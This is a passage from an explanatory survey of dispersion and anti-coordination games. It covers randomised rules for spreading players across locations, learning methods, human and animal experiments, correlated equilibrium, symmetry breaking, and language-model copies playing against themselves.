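The basic rule is the fastest possible only for two or three players. With four, two players may end up at each of two locations. Under the basic rule, each player then draws among all four locations, and the expected remaining delay is 3.10 periods. The delay falls to 2.98 periods if each player instead stays with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to one of the two empty locations. The best probability of staying is slightly higher, at 0.5118, according to *Dispersion Games* (Grenager, Powers and Shoham, 2002).

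With five or more players, the group can gain more by using the sizes of the crowds. Suppose three players are at one location, two are at another and three locations are empty. The players cannot tell the empty locations apart, but everyone can tell the crowd of three from the pair. So the three can draw among the three empty locations while the pair draws between the two locations already in use, and the two groups cannot collide with each other. The chance of complete success in the next period is 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/9, compared with 3.8% if all five draw among all five locations. The expected remaining delay falls from about 3.5 periods to 2.37.

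Alpern and Reyniers call such a pattern a *dynamic focal point*. An ordinary focal point stands out because of something the players knew beforehand, such as where the trains run. A dynamic focal point arises by chance during play, and it helps players go to different places instead of the same one. A pattern qualifies if the group can reduce its expected delay by changing the basic rule at that pattern alone. The change can affect only which crowd sizes players consider when they draw, and they must still choose with equal probability among the locations they consider. Dynamic focal points exist for every group of five or more players and for no smaller group. The average gain is small. Five players fall into a three and a two in only 6.4% of first draws, so the new rule reduces their expected delay from 2.49 periods to 2.42.

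Names for the locations can help in the same way. Suppose four players are in two pairs, and everyone knows the crowded locations as 1 and 2 and the empty ones as 3 and 4. The pair at 1 can choose at random between 1 and 3, and the pair at 2 between 2 and 4. Each pair then has two locations to itself, and the expected delay falls to 2.67 periods. With three players or fewer, names for the locations make no difference. Names for the players help more, cutting the expected delay for three players from 13/8 periods to 5/6.

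### When players see less

All these results require players to know which locations have exactly one occupant, so that they can avoid them. The outcome changes considerably if players know only whether someone else is at their own location.

*Dispersion processes* (Cooper, McDowell and colleagues, 2017) studies particles that all start at one point of a network. A particle that is alone stays, and one that has company jumps to a random neighbouring point, which may already be occupied. When every point neighbours every other, the time the particles take to separate grows with the logarithm of the number of points if there are fewer than half as many particles as points, and exponentially if there are more.

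Suppose *M* players share *K* places and all but one have settled. The remaining player lands on an occupied place with probability of about *M*/*K*, and then two players have to move. Each moving player therefore leads on average to 2*M*/*K* moving players in the next period. This number is below 1 when *M* is less than half of *K*, so the movement dies out. When *M* is more than half of *K*, the number of moving players tends to grow from one period to the next, and the group stays unsettled. De Ambroggio, Makai and Panagiotou (2023) show in *Dispersion on the Complete Graph* that when *M* is half of *K*, the time to settle grows with the square root of *K*.

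Players can raise this limit by being slower to leave. If each player who shares a place moves with probability *p*, the limit rises from half the places to a share of 1 − *p*/2. With *p* = 1/2, groups that fill up to three quarters of the places can separate quickly, and with *p* = 1/10 the limit is 95%. When two players collide, only one needs to leave, and a small *p* makes it likely that one goes and the other stays. But separating takes longer with a small *p* because the players move less often. No fixed *p* is small enough if every place has to be filled.

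Biswas and colleagues simulate a similar problem in which diners know only how many people came to their own restaurant the day before. Under one rule, a diner who was one of *m* customers returns with probability 1/*m* and otherwise picks another restaurant at random. The share of diners who eat rises from 63% to about 80% within ten days and stays there. A diner who ate alone always comes back, but hungry diners keep arriving at restaurants that are already taken. In a second version, the diner who ate yesterday always returns and only the others may move on. Once a restaurant has had a customer, it always has at least one, so eventually everyone eats. This took about 2.7 days per diner in the simulations, or some 4,350 days for 1,600 diners, because the last hungry diner has to find the one empty restaurant by chance. If the hungry diners could see which restaurants had exactly one customer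 and avoid them, the stay-if-alone rule would take fewer than 20 days on average.

Groups can also take longer to spread out when players can see and move only locally. Simanjuntak (2014), in *A Network Dispersion Problem for Non-communicating Agents*, considers museum guards who share no common language, see only who is in their own room, and can move only to a neighbouring room. With three guards and three rooms in a row, the best rule that depends on the number of guards in the room takes an average of 3.40 periods from a random start to get one guard into each room. This is about twice the 13/8 periods for players who can see and reach every location. Under this rule, a guard who is alone stays, a guard in a pair stays with probability 0.46, and a guard in a group of three stays with probability 0.13.

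Guards should be allowed to join someone who is alone here. If two guards are in an end room and one is in the middle, the pair can only reach the empty room by passing through the middle. The best rule from this position is for everyone to move in every period. The pair goes to the middle room while the third guard goes to one of the ends. In the next period the third guard returns to the middle, and the other two each pick an end at random. They pick different ends half the time, and otherwise they share an end room again and repeat the process. The guards take four periods on average to reach separate rooms.

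### Learning rules

Players could use a general method of learning from experience instead of a rule designed for this problem. Grenager and colleagues compared several methods in simulations, averaging over 1,000 trials for each group size. All the players in a trial used the same method.

| Method | What each player has to see | How the number of rounds grows with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone redraws | whether the group has fully separated | exponentially |
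| Fictitious play | every player's choice | exponentially |
| Q-learning | number of players on own action | linearly |
| Freeze | number of players on own action | linearly |
| Stay if alone | number of players on every action | logarithmically |

In *fictitious play*, each player assumes that the others choose with fixed probabilities, estimates these from past rounds and picks the best reply. The assumption is wrong when everyone is learning at once. If Ana and Ben both go to the station, each expects the other to return there, so both go to the airport. Groups can cycle like this forever. Grenager and colleagues avoided it by adding a random error of up to 1% to each player's estimate of an action's value. Every group then separated eventually, but the number of rounds still grew exponentially, even though this method uses more information than any other in the table.

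*Q-learning* is a standard reinforcement learning method in which a player keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning did much better, but partly because of how the researchers set it up. They rewarded each player for being on an uncrowded action rather than for the group's success, so players could tell whether their own choice had helped. They also set the starting estimates between the reward for being alone and the reward for sharing with one other player. A player who was alone therefore got more than it had estimated and tended to stay, which is close to the stay-if-alone rule.

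Under the *freeze* rule, players choose at random until the first time they are alone, then keep that action from then on, even if somebody joins them. This needs very little information, but unsettled players keep trying actions that are already taken. For the stay-if-alone rule, Grenager and colleagues could prove only that the number of rounds is at most proportional to the group's size. In their simulations, the number of rounds grew with the logarithm of the group's size, as implied by the theorem that Cigler and Faltings quote.

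They also extended the stay-if-alone rule to groups with more players than actions, where each action should have about *n*/*k* players. A player on an action with no more than its share stays. A player on an overcrowded action with *m* players stays with probability (*n*/*k*)/*m*, so that *n*/*k* players remain on average, and the others move at random to actions that still have room. With six players and three actions, for example, each player in a crowd of four stays with probability 1/2, so two remain on average.

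Cigler and Faltings use a different rule for radio channels when there are at least as many transmitters as channels, so that some may have to stay silent. Every transmitter starts on a random channel. A transmitter that gets through keeps its channel, while one that collides gives up with a fixed probability and otherwise tries the same channel again. Those that have given up listen to a random channel in each round and take it if it is free. Cigler and Faltings prove that the expected time until every channel has exactly one user grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of transmitters and channels.

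### What people do

People choose less consistently when they need to differ from others than when they need to match them. Chierchia, Nagel and Coricelli (2018), in *“Betting on nature” or “betting on others”*, had 75 students in Trento, Italy, choose between a sure sum and a gamble that paid either €15 or nothing. In the entry game, the gamble paid only if the student's partner took the sure sum, so students did best by choosing the opposite of their partner. In the stag hunt, it paid only if the partner gambled too. Two other versions replaced the partner with a draw from an urn, one with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds.

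The sure sum took 19 values between €1 and €15. Each student made 76 decisions, facing every value once in each version, in random order and with a new partner each time. Students learned no results until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one decision drawn at random. The experiment therefore shows how people choose when they need to differ, but not how quickly they would end up making different choices over repeated attempts.

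The researchers then put each student's choices in order of the sure sum and counted how often the student switched between the two options. A student who gambles until the sure sum is large enough, and then always takes it, switches once. In the stag hunt 42% of students did this, compared with 19% in the entry game. Students switched 2.7 times on average in the stag hunt and 4 times in the entry game, with medians of 1 and 3. The lotteries did not differ significantly from the stag hunt. Students took longer to decide to gamble in the entry game than in any other version.

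Students switched far more often in the entry game than in the lottery with unknown odds, even though, on average, they would give up the gamble for about the same guaranteed sum in both. Not knowing the odds therefore does not explain the switching.

Chierchia and colleagues explain the difference by how many steps ahead people think. A student who expects the partner to choose at random values the gamble at €7.50 and gambles when the sure sum is below that. A student who expects partners to reason this way should avoid gambling when they do. This student gambles when the sure sum is up to €3, takes the sure sum from €4 to €7.50, gambles again up to about €12 and then takes the sure sum, which makes three switches. Three was the most common number in the entry game, at 25% of students. In the stag hunt, thinking further ahead doesn't change the choice, since a student who expects the partner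 to gamble should gamble too. With a mixture of shallow and deep thinkers taken from earlier research, the predicted average for the entry game is 3.9 switches, close to the observed 4. But 22% of the people in that mixture choose at random, and they account for about half of the predicted switches.

The students randomised less than the mixed equilibrium requires. In the entry game, a player who cares only about average winnings is willing to randomise when the gamble is worth exactly the sure sum *s*, which happens if the other player takes the sure sum with probability *s*/15. If all the students had taken the sure sum with that probability, they would have switched about seven times on average. Carelessness alone does not explain the switching, because students who switched more often had higher expected earnings in the entry game, though the correlation was weak (0.28), while in both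 lotteries those who switched more had lower expected earnings.

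## Assigning roles to players who want the same thing

Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara all know a rule that sends whoever comes first in the alphabet to the station, the next to the airport and the last to the bus terminal. By following it, they go to different places on the first attempt, which would happen only 22% of the time if they chose at random. Their names don't affect the payoffs, but following the rule is a strict equilibrium because it sends each player to a different place.

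Using the names as labels still leaves six ways to pair the three friends with the three places. But the friends are now sure to succeed if they all pick the same pairing, so they can treat the problem as a matching game. People do well in matching games when one option stands out. If the places also have a familiar order, such as distance from the city centre, then pairing names with places in order stands out.

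A rule that assigns roles by label also works for other groups and on other days, so people need to agree on it only once. "First come, first served" uses order of arrival as the label. Other labels include seat numbers and the role names that programmers give to otherwise identical software agents. Alpern and Reyniers write that when both the players and the places have labels, "the problem disappears", because player 1 can go to place 1, player 2 to place 2, and so on. Their example is a company car park where each space is marked with the name of the person allowed to use it.

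### Conventions that prevent fights

Biologists use the same idea to explain why animals often settle disputes without fighting. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) study what they call an uncorrelated asymmetry, a difference between two contestants that affects neither what they stand to gain nor who would win a fight. In their example, one animal discovered a resource and the other came later.

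In one of their models, two animals want the same resource. Each can escalate, or it can display and retreat if the other escalates. If both display, each has an equal chance of getting the resource. If both escalate, one wins it and the other is injured. The table shows an animal's average payoff when the resource is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 6.

| | Other escalates | Other displays |
|---|---|---|
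| Escalate | −2 | 2 |
| Display | 0 | 1 |

Each animal does best by doing the opposite of the other. Maynard Smith and Parker look for an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, one that no rare alternative can beat once the whole population has adopted it. If the animals can't tell who came first, the stable strategy is to escalate with a probability equal to the value of the resource divided by the payoff lost to injury, which is 1/3 here. The average payoff is then 2/3, and both animals escalate in one meeting out of nine.

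If both animals know which arrived first, the rule "escalate if first, retreat if second" is stable. An animal that follows it gets 2 when first and 0 when second, so it averages 1 if it is first half the time. In the same population, an animal that ignored the order of arrival and escalated a third of the time would average only 1/3, because it would sometimes fight a first arrival that won't retreat and sometimes fail to claim what the other animal would have given up.

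The opposite convention, "escalate if second, retreat if first", is equally stable. The label makes a convention possible, but the payoffs don't determine which one a population will adopt.

Maynard Smith and Parker suspect that every real difference between contestants has some effect. For example, an animal that already holds a territory may have built a nest there and so have more to lose. They study the case where the difference has no effect because it shows that animals could settle contests by convention even if differences in strength or value were very small. When one contestant has more to gain, there can still be two stable conventions, including a "paradoxical" one in which the animal with less to gain persists. But they show that in one such contest, a population that starts by ignoring the difference will evolve towards the convention that favours the animal with more to gain,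 so a slight advantage can decide which convention emerges.

A convention also requires both sides to know their roles. If neither animal knows which came first, they can't use the order of arrival. If their information is imperfect, some fights will still happen.

### Correlated equilibrium

Players without a suitable label can get one from a random draw. Suppose another friend, Dana, shuffles three cards marked "station", "airport" and "terminal" and deals one each to Ana, Ben and Clara, who see only their own cards. This is an example of a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In general, someone draws a profile at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own part. The draw is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from their part while the others follow theirs.

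If Ana's card says "station", she knows that the other two have the airport and the terminal, but not who has which. Under the individual rule, she gets 1 by going to the station and 0 by going anywhere else, so she follows the card. Everyone gets 1, compared with an average of 4/9 when they choose independently at random.

The cards also work if the places differ in value. Suppose being alone is worth 3 at the station, 2 at the airport, and 1 at the terminal, and sharing any place is worth 0. If Clara is dealt the terminal, she would prefer the station, but somebody is already going there, so she would get 0 by switching and 1 by following her card. Each friend is equally likely to get each card, so each friend's expected payoff is 2.

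Without the cards or any other label, the friends have only one equilibrium in which they all follow the same strategy. Each friend is willing to randomise only if every place offers the same expected payoff. A friend who chooses a place worth *v* receives that value only if both of the others stay away. If each friend chooses that place with probability *p*, the expected payoff from going there is *v*(1 − *p*)², which must be equal for all three places. This gives probabilities of about 49.5% for the station, 38.1% for the airport and 12.5% for the terminal, and an expected payoff of 0.77.

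| How the friends choose | Chance that all differ | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at random | 14% | 0.77 each |
| By Dana's cards | 100% | 2 each |
| By alphabetical order | 100% | Ana 3, Ben 2, Clara 1 |

Even the friend who gets the terminal does better than by random choice.

The friends could also use a signal that everyone sees, such as a die roll, but then they need labels as well. Without labels, if they all use the same rule to turn the roll into a place, they will all go to the same place. Dana's cards avoid this by giving each friend a different message. With names as labels, the friends could agree that on a 1 or 2 they take the places in alphabetical order, on a 3 or 4 everyone moves one place along from there, and on a 5 or 6 everyone moves two places along.

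Private messages can sometimes achieve more than a public signal. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates this with the game of Chicken. If both drivers swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7, and if neither swerves, both get 0. Tossing a public coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 4.5. Instead, someone could draw one of three outcomes with equal probability (both swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second swerves) and tell each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, and expects 4 by obeying and 3.5 by driving on. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average.

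Private messages can raise the drivers' total payoff because they do better if they sometimes both swerve. In the all-different game, the best outcomes are already equilibria, so private messages can't raise the total payoff above what players can get with a public signal and labels.

Aumann also proves that a correlated equilibrium can arise without anyone handing out instructions. If all players start from the same beliefs about how the world might be, and it is common knowledge that each does what is best given their information, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. The result doesn't determine which one. Correlated equilibria include every Nash equilibrium as well as new ones, so the group could still end up in the one where Ana, Ben and Clara choose independently and usually collide. It still needs some way of settling on a good equilibrium.

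### Labelled players and unlabelled places

Labeling the players can help them even if the places have no names. In the repeated game of the previous section, labels cut the expected delay for three players from 13/8 periods to 5/6. Alpern and Reyniers suggest that the players could share a book of instructions for the tallest, the middle and the shortest player, called players 1, 2 and 3 here.

Suppose two players are together at one location, a third is alone at another, and a third location is empty. The book assigns player 1 to the empty location, player 2 to the one that had one person, and player 3 to the one that had two. Wherever each of them started, they separate in a single period, because they can tell the locations apart by how many people were at each.

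If all three are together, two locations are empty and nobody can tell them apart. The book tells player 1 to stay and the others to choose at random between the empty locations. Half the time they choose different ones and the group has separated. Otherwise two are together and one is alone, which takes one more period to fix. The average is 3/2 periods. The group starts with all three together with probability 1/9 and with two together with probability 6/9, so the expected delay is

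(1/9) × (3/2) + (6/9) × 1 = 5/6.

Players without labels did best when anyone who was alone stayed put, but here a player who is alone may have to move. If that player always stayed, the other two would have to separate by themselves, with one staying and one leaving. The book would have to give each player a fixed instruction for this situation, either "stay" or "leave". With three players and two instructions, at least two players must have the same one, and those two might be the pair. So no book that always keeps a lone player in place can guarantee success in one period.

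### Roles that emerge through play

Groups can also develop roles without a rule or a planner. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, had groups of six students play the same game for 100 rounds. In each round, a student could stay out and get $8 or enter a market and get $8 + $2 × (2.1 − *m*), where *m* is the number who entered. A lone entrant got $10.20, two entrants got $8.20 each and three got $6.20 each. In a pure equilibrium, exactly two students enter, because a third would get less than $8 and either of the two would lose 20 cents by leaving. There are 15 such equilibria, one for each possible pair. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each student enters with probability 0.22 and earns $8 on average.

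Duffy and Hopkins prove that two standard models of learning lead to a pure equilibrium in the long run, or close to one. In one model, players become more likely to repeat choices that have given them high payoffs. In the other, they also consider what they would have earned from the option they didn't choose. In both, small differences between players grow. If Ana enters more often than the others, entering becomes less profitable for them, so they enter less, which makes it more profitable for Ana. Although everyone began in the same position, the group eventually splits into players who consistently enter and players who consistently stay out.

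The experiment had nine sessions, three for each of three levels of information. In the first condition, students saw only their own payoffs and didn't know they were playing with other people. In the second, they knew the payoff rule and saw how many had entered in each round. In the third, they also saw what each of the others had done, listed by player number.

Students who saw individual choices sorted themselves most clearly into those who entered and those who stayed out. In one of their sessions, the same two students entered in each of the last 46 rounds and the other four stayed out. This kind of split held for the last 15 rounds of another session, but for only seven rounds in the third. In the other two conditions, the groups moved towards a fixed split but had not reached one by the end.

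Neither learning model predicts that seeing who entered helps, since a player's payoff depends only on how many entered. One explanation is that the player numbers worked as labels. Students who could see that player 3 always entered could plan around that, while those who saw only the total could not tell whether the same person entered each time. The evidence for the difference is limited, though, because there were only three sessions per condition.

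Sorting was also costly. In all nine sessions, students earned less on average over the 100 rounds than the $8 they could have earned by never entering. In the session that sorted earliest, three students competed for two places, and their average payoff fell to $6.20 in rounds 31 to 40. One of them eventually gave up, and the other two then each earned 20 cents a round more than those who stayed out.

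### One stubborn player and one flexible player

Pairs can also divide a task when one player sticks to a choice and the other adapts. In *Self-organized division of cognitive labor* (Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone, 2021), 45 pairs of students searched a grid of 64 tiles for a unicorn over 60 rounds. In each round, the unicorn had a 50% chance of being under one of the tiles. The students worked on separate computers and couldn't talk. Each saw only the tiles they had uncovered, which of those their partner had also uncovered, and their partner's guesses about whether the unicorn was there. Players earned 32 points for a correct guess, lost 64 for a wrong one, and each lost a point for every tile that both had uncovered.

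If both students searched the whole grid, each would get 32 − 64 = −32 points. If they split it and trusted each other's guesses, each would get 32. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to divide 64 tiles between two people, and all of them give the same payoffs.

Of the 45 pairs, 26 found a stable division. Each used one of four divisions: left and right, top and bottom, inside and outside, or one student searching everything and the other nothing. Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone score a division as the number of tiles that at least one student uncovered minus the number that both uncovered, divided by 64. In rounds without a unicorn, the average score rose from 0.36 in the first round to 0.74 in the last. No pair settled on a division in fewer than 11 rounds, and most successful pairs took about 20.

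Focal points helped by reducing the possible divisions of the grid to a few that stood out. The students still had to work out who would take which half, because focal points don't help two identical players choose different places. When both had uncovered many of the same tiles, they did best in the next round if one repeated their previous choice and the other changed. Students changed their search area less from round to round when it was close to an obvious half of the grid. If most of the overlapping tiles were on the right, the partner was probably searching the right half, so it made sense to move left.

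In the researchers' simulations, players who tended to repeat choices that had scored well learned to divide the grid. Pairs learned faster if each player also favored whichever half they had nearly covered and avoided the half where the two had overlapped. So a chance difference, such as one player searching most of one side, can become a role.

### Reactors and non-reactors

Larger groups sometimes need only a few people to act on new information. In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, Roberts and Goldstone (2011) asked 106 students, in 18 groups of 2 to 17, to enter numbers that added up to a target. In each game, a computer picked a target from 51 to 100, and each student entered a number from 0 to 50 without talking to the others. If the sum was wrong, everyone in the group saw the same message and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In half of the ten games the message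 showed only whether the sum was too high or too low, and in the other half it also showed by how much.

Suppose 17 players each choose a number, and the sum is 3 below the target. One player could fix this by adding 3, but if all 17 do, the sum rises by 51 and overshoots by 48. If everyone leaves it to someone else, the sum doesn't change. Some players need to change their numbers while the rest keep theirs the same.

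| Group size | Average rounds when told the difference | Average rounds when told only too high or too low |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 to 7 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| 10 or more | 11.1 | 12.0 |

In the groups of ten or more, some students kept adjusting their numbers while others changed theirs little or not at all. Groups whose members differed more in how much they adjusted reached the target faster. In interviews, many students from large groups said they had stopped reacting near the target because they expected someone else to react. In each large group, at least one person tried to offset an expected overreaction by moving the other way, which slowed the group down.

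The evidence that roles developed over time is weaker. Differences between members of the large groups grew over the ten games, but the increase was only marginally significant overall (p = 0.068) and was clear only when students knew the size of the error. Only four groups had ten or more members. In the smallest groups, members became more alike.

Part of the pattern may arise without players deliberately choosing roles. Roberts and Goldstone simulated players who all followed the same rule. Each started with a random adjustment size and reduced it only when the message switched between "too high" and "too low". When messages gave only the direction of the error, the simulated players took 10.3 rounds on average, compared with 10.5 for the students.

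### When one role pays more

Under the alphabetical rule, with places worth 3, 2 and 1, Ana always gets 3 and Clara always gets 1. Clara can't improve on this alone, since she would get 0 by joining Ana or Ben. She also does better than the 0.77 she would expect if nobody had a role. So the rule can last even though it is unfair to her, and the reverse order would last just as well.

*The Evolution of Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* (Staab, 2020) shows how unequal roles could arise among people who start out identical. People meet in pairs, and one needs to lead while the other follows. Suppose the leader gets 3, the follower gets 1, and both get 0 if they choose the same role. If nothing tells them apart, each leads with probability 3/4 and gets 0.75 on average, less than the 1 a follower gets when roles are clear.

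Now suppose that people can see how much others consume and let the richer of any two lead. At first everyone has the same amount, so this rule doesn't help them. But someone who makes a small fair bet will end up slightly richer or slightly poorer than everyone else. If they win, they lead in every meeting and get 3. If they lose, they always follow and get 1, which is still more than 0.75. Staab assumes that each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the one before, so the bet alone would make the person worse off, but if the stake is small enough, having a clear role more than makes up for this.

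In the stable outcome of this model, people gamble until they differ in wealth, and their rank decides their role. This unequal society has higher total fitness, meaning expected number of offspring, than if everyone had stayed equal and chosen roles at random. Staab suggests that this could help explain why people care about status and why young men take risks to gain it, but he does not test this interpretation.

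In this model, a label must also be reliable enough for people to act on it. A person labeled "follow" gets 1 by following if the other leads, and 3 by leading if the other follows, so they should follow only if they are more than 75% sure that the other person will lead. If leading paid 9, they would need to be more than 90% sure. The more unequal the roles are, the more easily mistakes about rank undermine the convention.

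Rank gives each person a different label, but a label such as gender divides a population into only a few types. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) that such types help people take complementary roles, and that the same process can leave one type with the worse role. People only need to notice the types and learn to behave differently towards their own type and other types, even if the types have the same abilities and preferences.

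Suppose, using Staab's payoffs, that there are two types of equal size, meetings are random, and type A leads whenever it meets type B. Two people of the same type still choose at random and expect 0.75. Members of type A then average (3 + 0.75)/2 = 1.875, and members of type B average (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875. Both do better than the 0.75 they would get if nobody noticed types. A member of type B who tried to lead against type A would get 0 instead of 1, so the inequality persists even if no one in type B thinks it is fair.

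Maynard Smith and Parker argue that if a fixed trait such as skin colour settles contests between animals, the same individuals will usually have the better role. Natural selection will then favour the trait even though it doesn't help in a fight.

Players may stop following a convention that treats them too badly. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argues that animals won't respect a label that makes them permanent losers if the contests matter a great deal. Suppose territories last a long time, vacant ones are rare, and only animals with a territory can breed. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory has almost no chance of offspring. It has little to lose by fighting, even at the risk of death, and if it wins, others will let it keep the territory. Respect for ownership therefore gives animals without territories more reason to fight,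 until the convention breaks down. Grafen calls this the "desperado effect".

Grafen argues that Maynard Smith and Parker's explanation works best for contests with low stakes, such as those between butterflies over patches of sunlight on a woodland floor, where patches don't last long and new ones keep appearing. He thinks owners win disputes over long-term territories because they are better fighters. Many animals that appear to defer to an owner may be checking whether the territory is vacant or how strong its owner is.

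The three friends can have a mild version of this problem. If the payoff for being alone at the terminal were 0 instead of 1, Clara could join Ana at the station and reduce Ana's payoff without reducing her own. The alphabetical rule would still be an equilibrium, but only a weak one.

### Taking turns

Grafen points out that deciding contests by age avoids the desperado effect. If the older animal always wins, young animals lose now but can expect to win later, so they have a future to protect. A rule that favoured the young would not be stable, because old animals would have nothing to lose by fighting.

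Players who meet repeatedly can take turns more quickly than that. Suppose the friends expect a visitor every month and move one place along each time.

| Month | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | station, 3 | airport, 2 | terminal, 1 |
| 2 | airport, 2 | terminal, 1 | station, 3 |
| 3 | terminal, 1 | station, 3 | airport, 2 |

By taking turns, each friend gets 6 over three months. Everyone follows the rotation because each month's plan is an equilibrium, and anyone who broke it would get 0 that month. Dealing Dana's cards each month gives the same average, but the totals vary by chance. Over 30 months, each friend would get exactly 60 by taking turns, whereas with the cards each friend's total would have a standard deviation of about 4.5.

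Taking turns still requires something to tell the players apart, since they need to know who starts where, and they can use chance for this. If the places have a known order, the friends can choose at random until they separate, then all move one place along each month.

A public signal can also help players share the better roles. Cigler and Faltings let radio transmitters use a signal unrelated to the game, such as a clock or the decimal part of a share price. The transmitters give it a meaning by acting differently for each value. A transmitter that has to stay silent at one value may use the channel at another, so the channel can be in constant use without always going to the same transmitters.

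The six students in Duffy and Hopkins's game could take turns in two ways. They could form three pairs and have a different pair enter each round. Each student would average $8.07 a round, and nobody could gain by deviating in any round. They would earn more, $8.37 on average, if one student entered at a time, since each would get $10.20 once every six rounds and $8 otherwise. But a second student could raise their own payoff from $8 to $8.20 by entering too, which would cost the first student $2. Taking turns as sole entrant therefore works only if students expect others to retaliate in later rounds against anyone who enters out of turn. Duffy and Hopkins saw no group do this, and they consider that level of coordination implausible.

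Taking turns is also less attractive if people get better at a role with practice. A friend who goes to the airport every time might learn where passengers come out and which flights tend to be late. Under a rotation, all three would have to learn this, and each would use it less often.

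## Players who reason alike

Sharing out places by name, by card or by rotation works because each friend ends up with a different instruction. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara have nothing like that to go on. Nobody arrived first, nobody deals cards, and they don't even have names. They are also equally clever and think in the same way. In that case they are certain to fail, by an argument with three premises:

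1. Every player has the same information.
2. Players with the same information reach the same conclusion.
3. No player's choice depends on chance.

If all three are true, everyone takes the same action. The friends all go to the station, or all to the airport, so nobody is ever alone. Players who chose at random would cover all three places 22% of the time.

Trying again doesn't help. After the first round, each friend knows that they went to the station and found two others there. They still have the same information, so they move together to the same next place, and this can go on forever. The stay-if-alone rule never applies because no one is ever alone.

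"Information" here includes what players know about themselves. If one player knows she is Ana and another knows he is Ben, the first premise is false and they can use the alphabetical rule. Players who reason identically will collide whether or not they know they are alike.

Computer scientists call the way out of this situation symmetry breaking. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trace the result to Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that identical processors without names cannot break symmetry if they all follow a fixed program.

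### Expecting others to think as you do

In a matching game, the same three premises guarantee success, at least when the players use the same names for the places. Knowing that they reason alike also helps the players. If Ana is sure that Ben will reach whatever conclusion she reaches, and she concludes that she should go to the station, she can expect him to be there.

When Ana and Ben need to act differently, Ana can't trust any definite conclusion about what to do, because Ben will reach it too and she would then do better by choosing something else. The best they can both settle on is to each toss a coin.

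People seem to expect others to act as they do, even when that would make their own choice a bad one. Rubinstein and Salant (2016), in *Isn't everyone like me?*, used a game with two players and two actions in which players who care only about their own payoff should be less inclined to choose an action the more they expect their opponent to choose it. Instead, these players were more likely to choose an action the more strongly they believed their opponent would choose it too. They may have chosen first and then assumed that others would do the same.

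Chierchia and Coricelli (2015), in *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination*, tested how people choose when they have reason to think their partner resembles them. The 68 participants, at the University of Southern California, first rated 100 adjectives, such as "disorganized", for how well each described them and for how much they liked the trait. They then played the same two games as the students in Trento, the stag hunt (gambling pays if the partner gambles too) and the entry game (gambling pays if the partner doesn't), choosing between a sure sum of $1 to $15 and a gamble worth $15. Before choosing, they saw whether their partner identified with the same three adjectives as they did.

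With a similar partner, people gambled more often in the stag hunt (p < 0.001) and less often in the entry game (p < 0.05). Similar pairs were better at choosing the same action but no better at choosing different ones (p = 0.23). Similarity still raised their expected payoff, by $0.50 in the stag hunt and $0.14 in the entry game.

It may seem odd that pairs could earn more in the entry game without differing more often. The reason is that people in this game gamble too much for their own good. If everyone gambles with probability *q* and the sure sum is *s*, the average payoff is

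*s*(1 − *q*) + 15*q*(1 − *q*).

In the mixed equilibrium, people gamble with probability *q* = 1 − *s*/15 and earn *s* on average, no more than if everyone had taken the sure sum. They would earn the most by gambling half that often. With a sure sum of $7.50, gambling half the time earns $7.50 on average, and partners take different actions 50% of the time. Gambling a quarter of the time earns $8.44, although partners then differ only 37.5% of the time. The participants' overall rates of gambling were close to the equilibrium (the correlation across sure sums was 0.97), so anything that made them more hesitant to gamble could raise their earnings.

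Similarity might have affected choices because participants liked similar partners, not because they could predict them. Someone who likes their partner might gamble in the stag hunt to help them, and leave the $15 to them in the entry game. Chierchia and Coricelli argue against this because liking alone should have favoured partners with likeable traits in every condition, and it didn't. But their own explanation, prediction, doesn't fully fit the results either. Two people who both call themselves neurotic should also be able to predict each other, yet similarity had no effect when it rested on traits that participants identified with but disliked. The researchers also used artificial partner ratings, because too few participants agreed on suitable adjectives, and calculated the payoffs from how other participants had chosen in the same condition.

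Friendship has a similar effect. *The differential impact of friendship on cooperative and competitive coordination* (Chierchia, Tufano and Coricelli, 2020) reports an experiment in which 78 people each played both games with a friend they had brought along and with strangers. Friends gambled more than strangers in the stag hunt and less in the entry game. They also coordinated better and earned more in the stag hunt, but these advantages shrank or disappeared in the entry game. The paper quotes an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which Tom likes the theatre and Dick likes dancing. Out of love, Tom insists on going to a dance and Dick insists on the theatre, and the more they love each other, the worse the conflict gets. Similarly, two considerate friends in the entry game can each leave the $15 for the other, so that neither gets it.

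### Copies of one language model

People are never exactly alike, so experiments with them can only show a tendency. Copies of one language model come much closer to meeting the three premises. They run the same program, and researchers can give them the same instructions. Their answers can still differ, because a model normally picks each word at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word.

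In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play against copies of themselves, once per game and without communication. Each copy knew that its opponent was the same model, and answered with a probability for each action, so it could randomise. The researchers scored each pair from −1, for the worst possible joint payoff, to 1, for the best. A score of 0 meant that the pair did as well as in the equilibrium where both players follow the same strategy, or in the worst such equilibrium if there were several.

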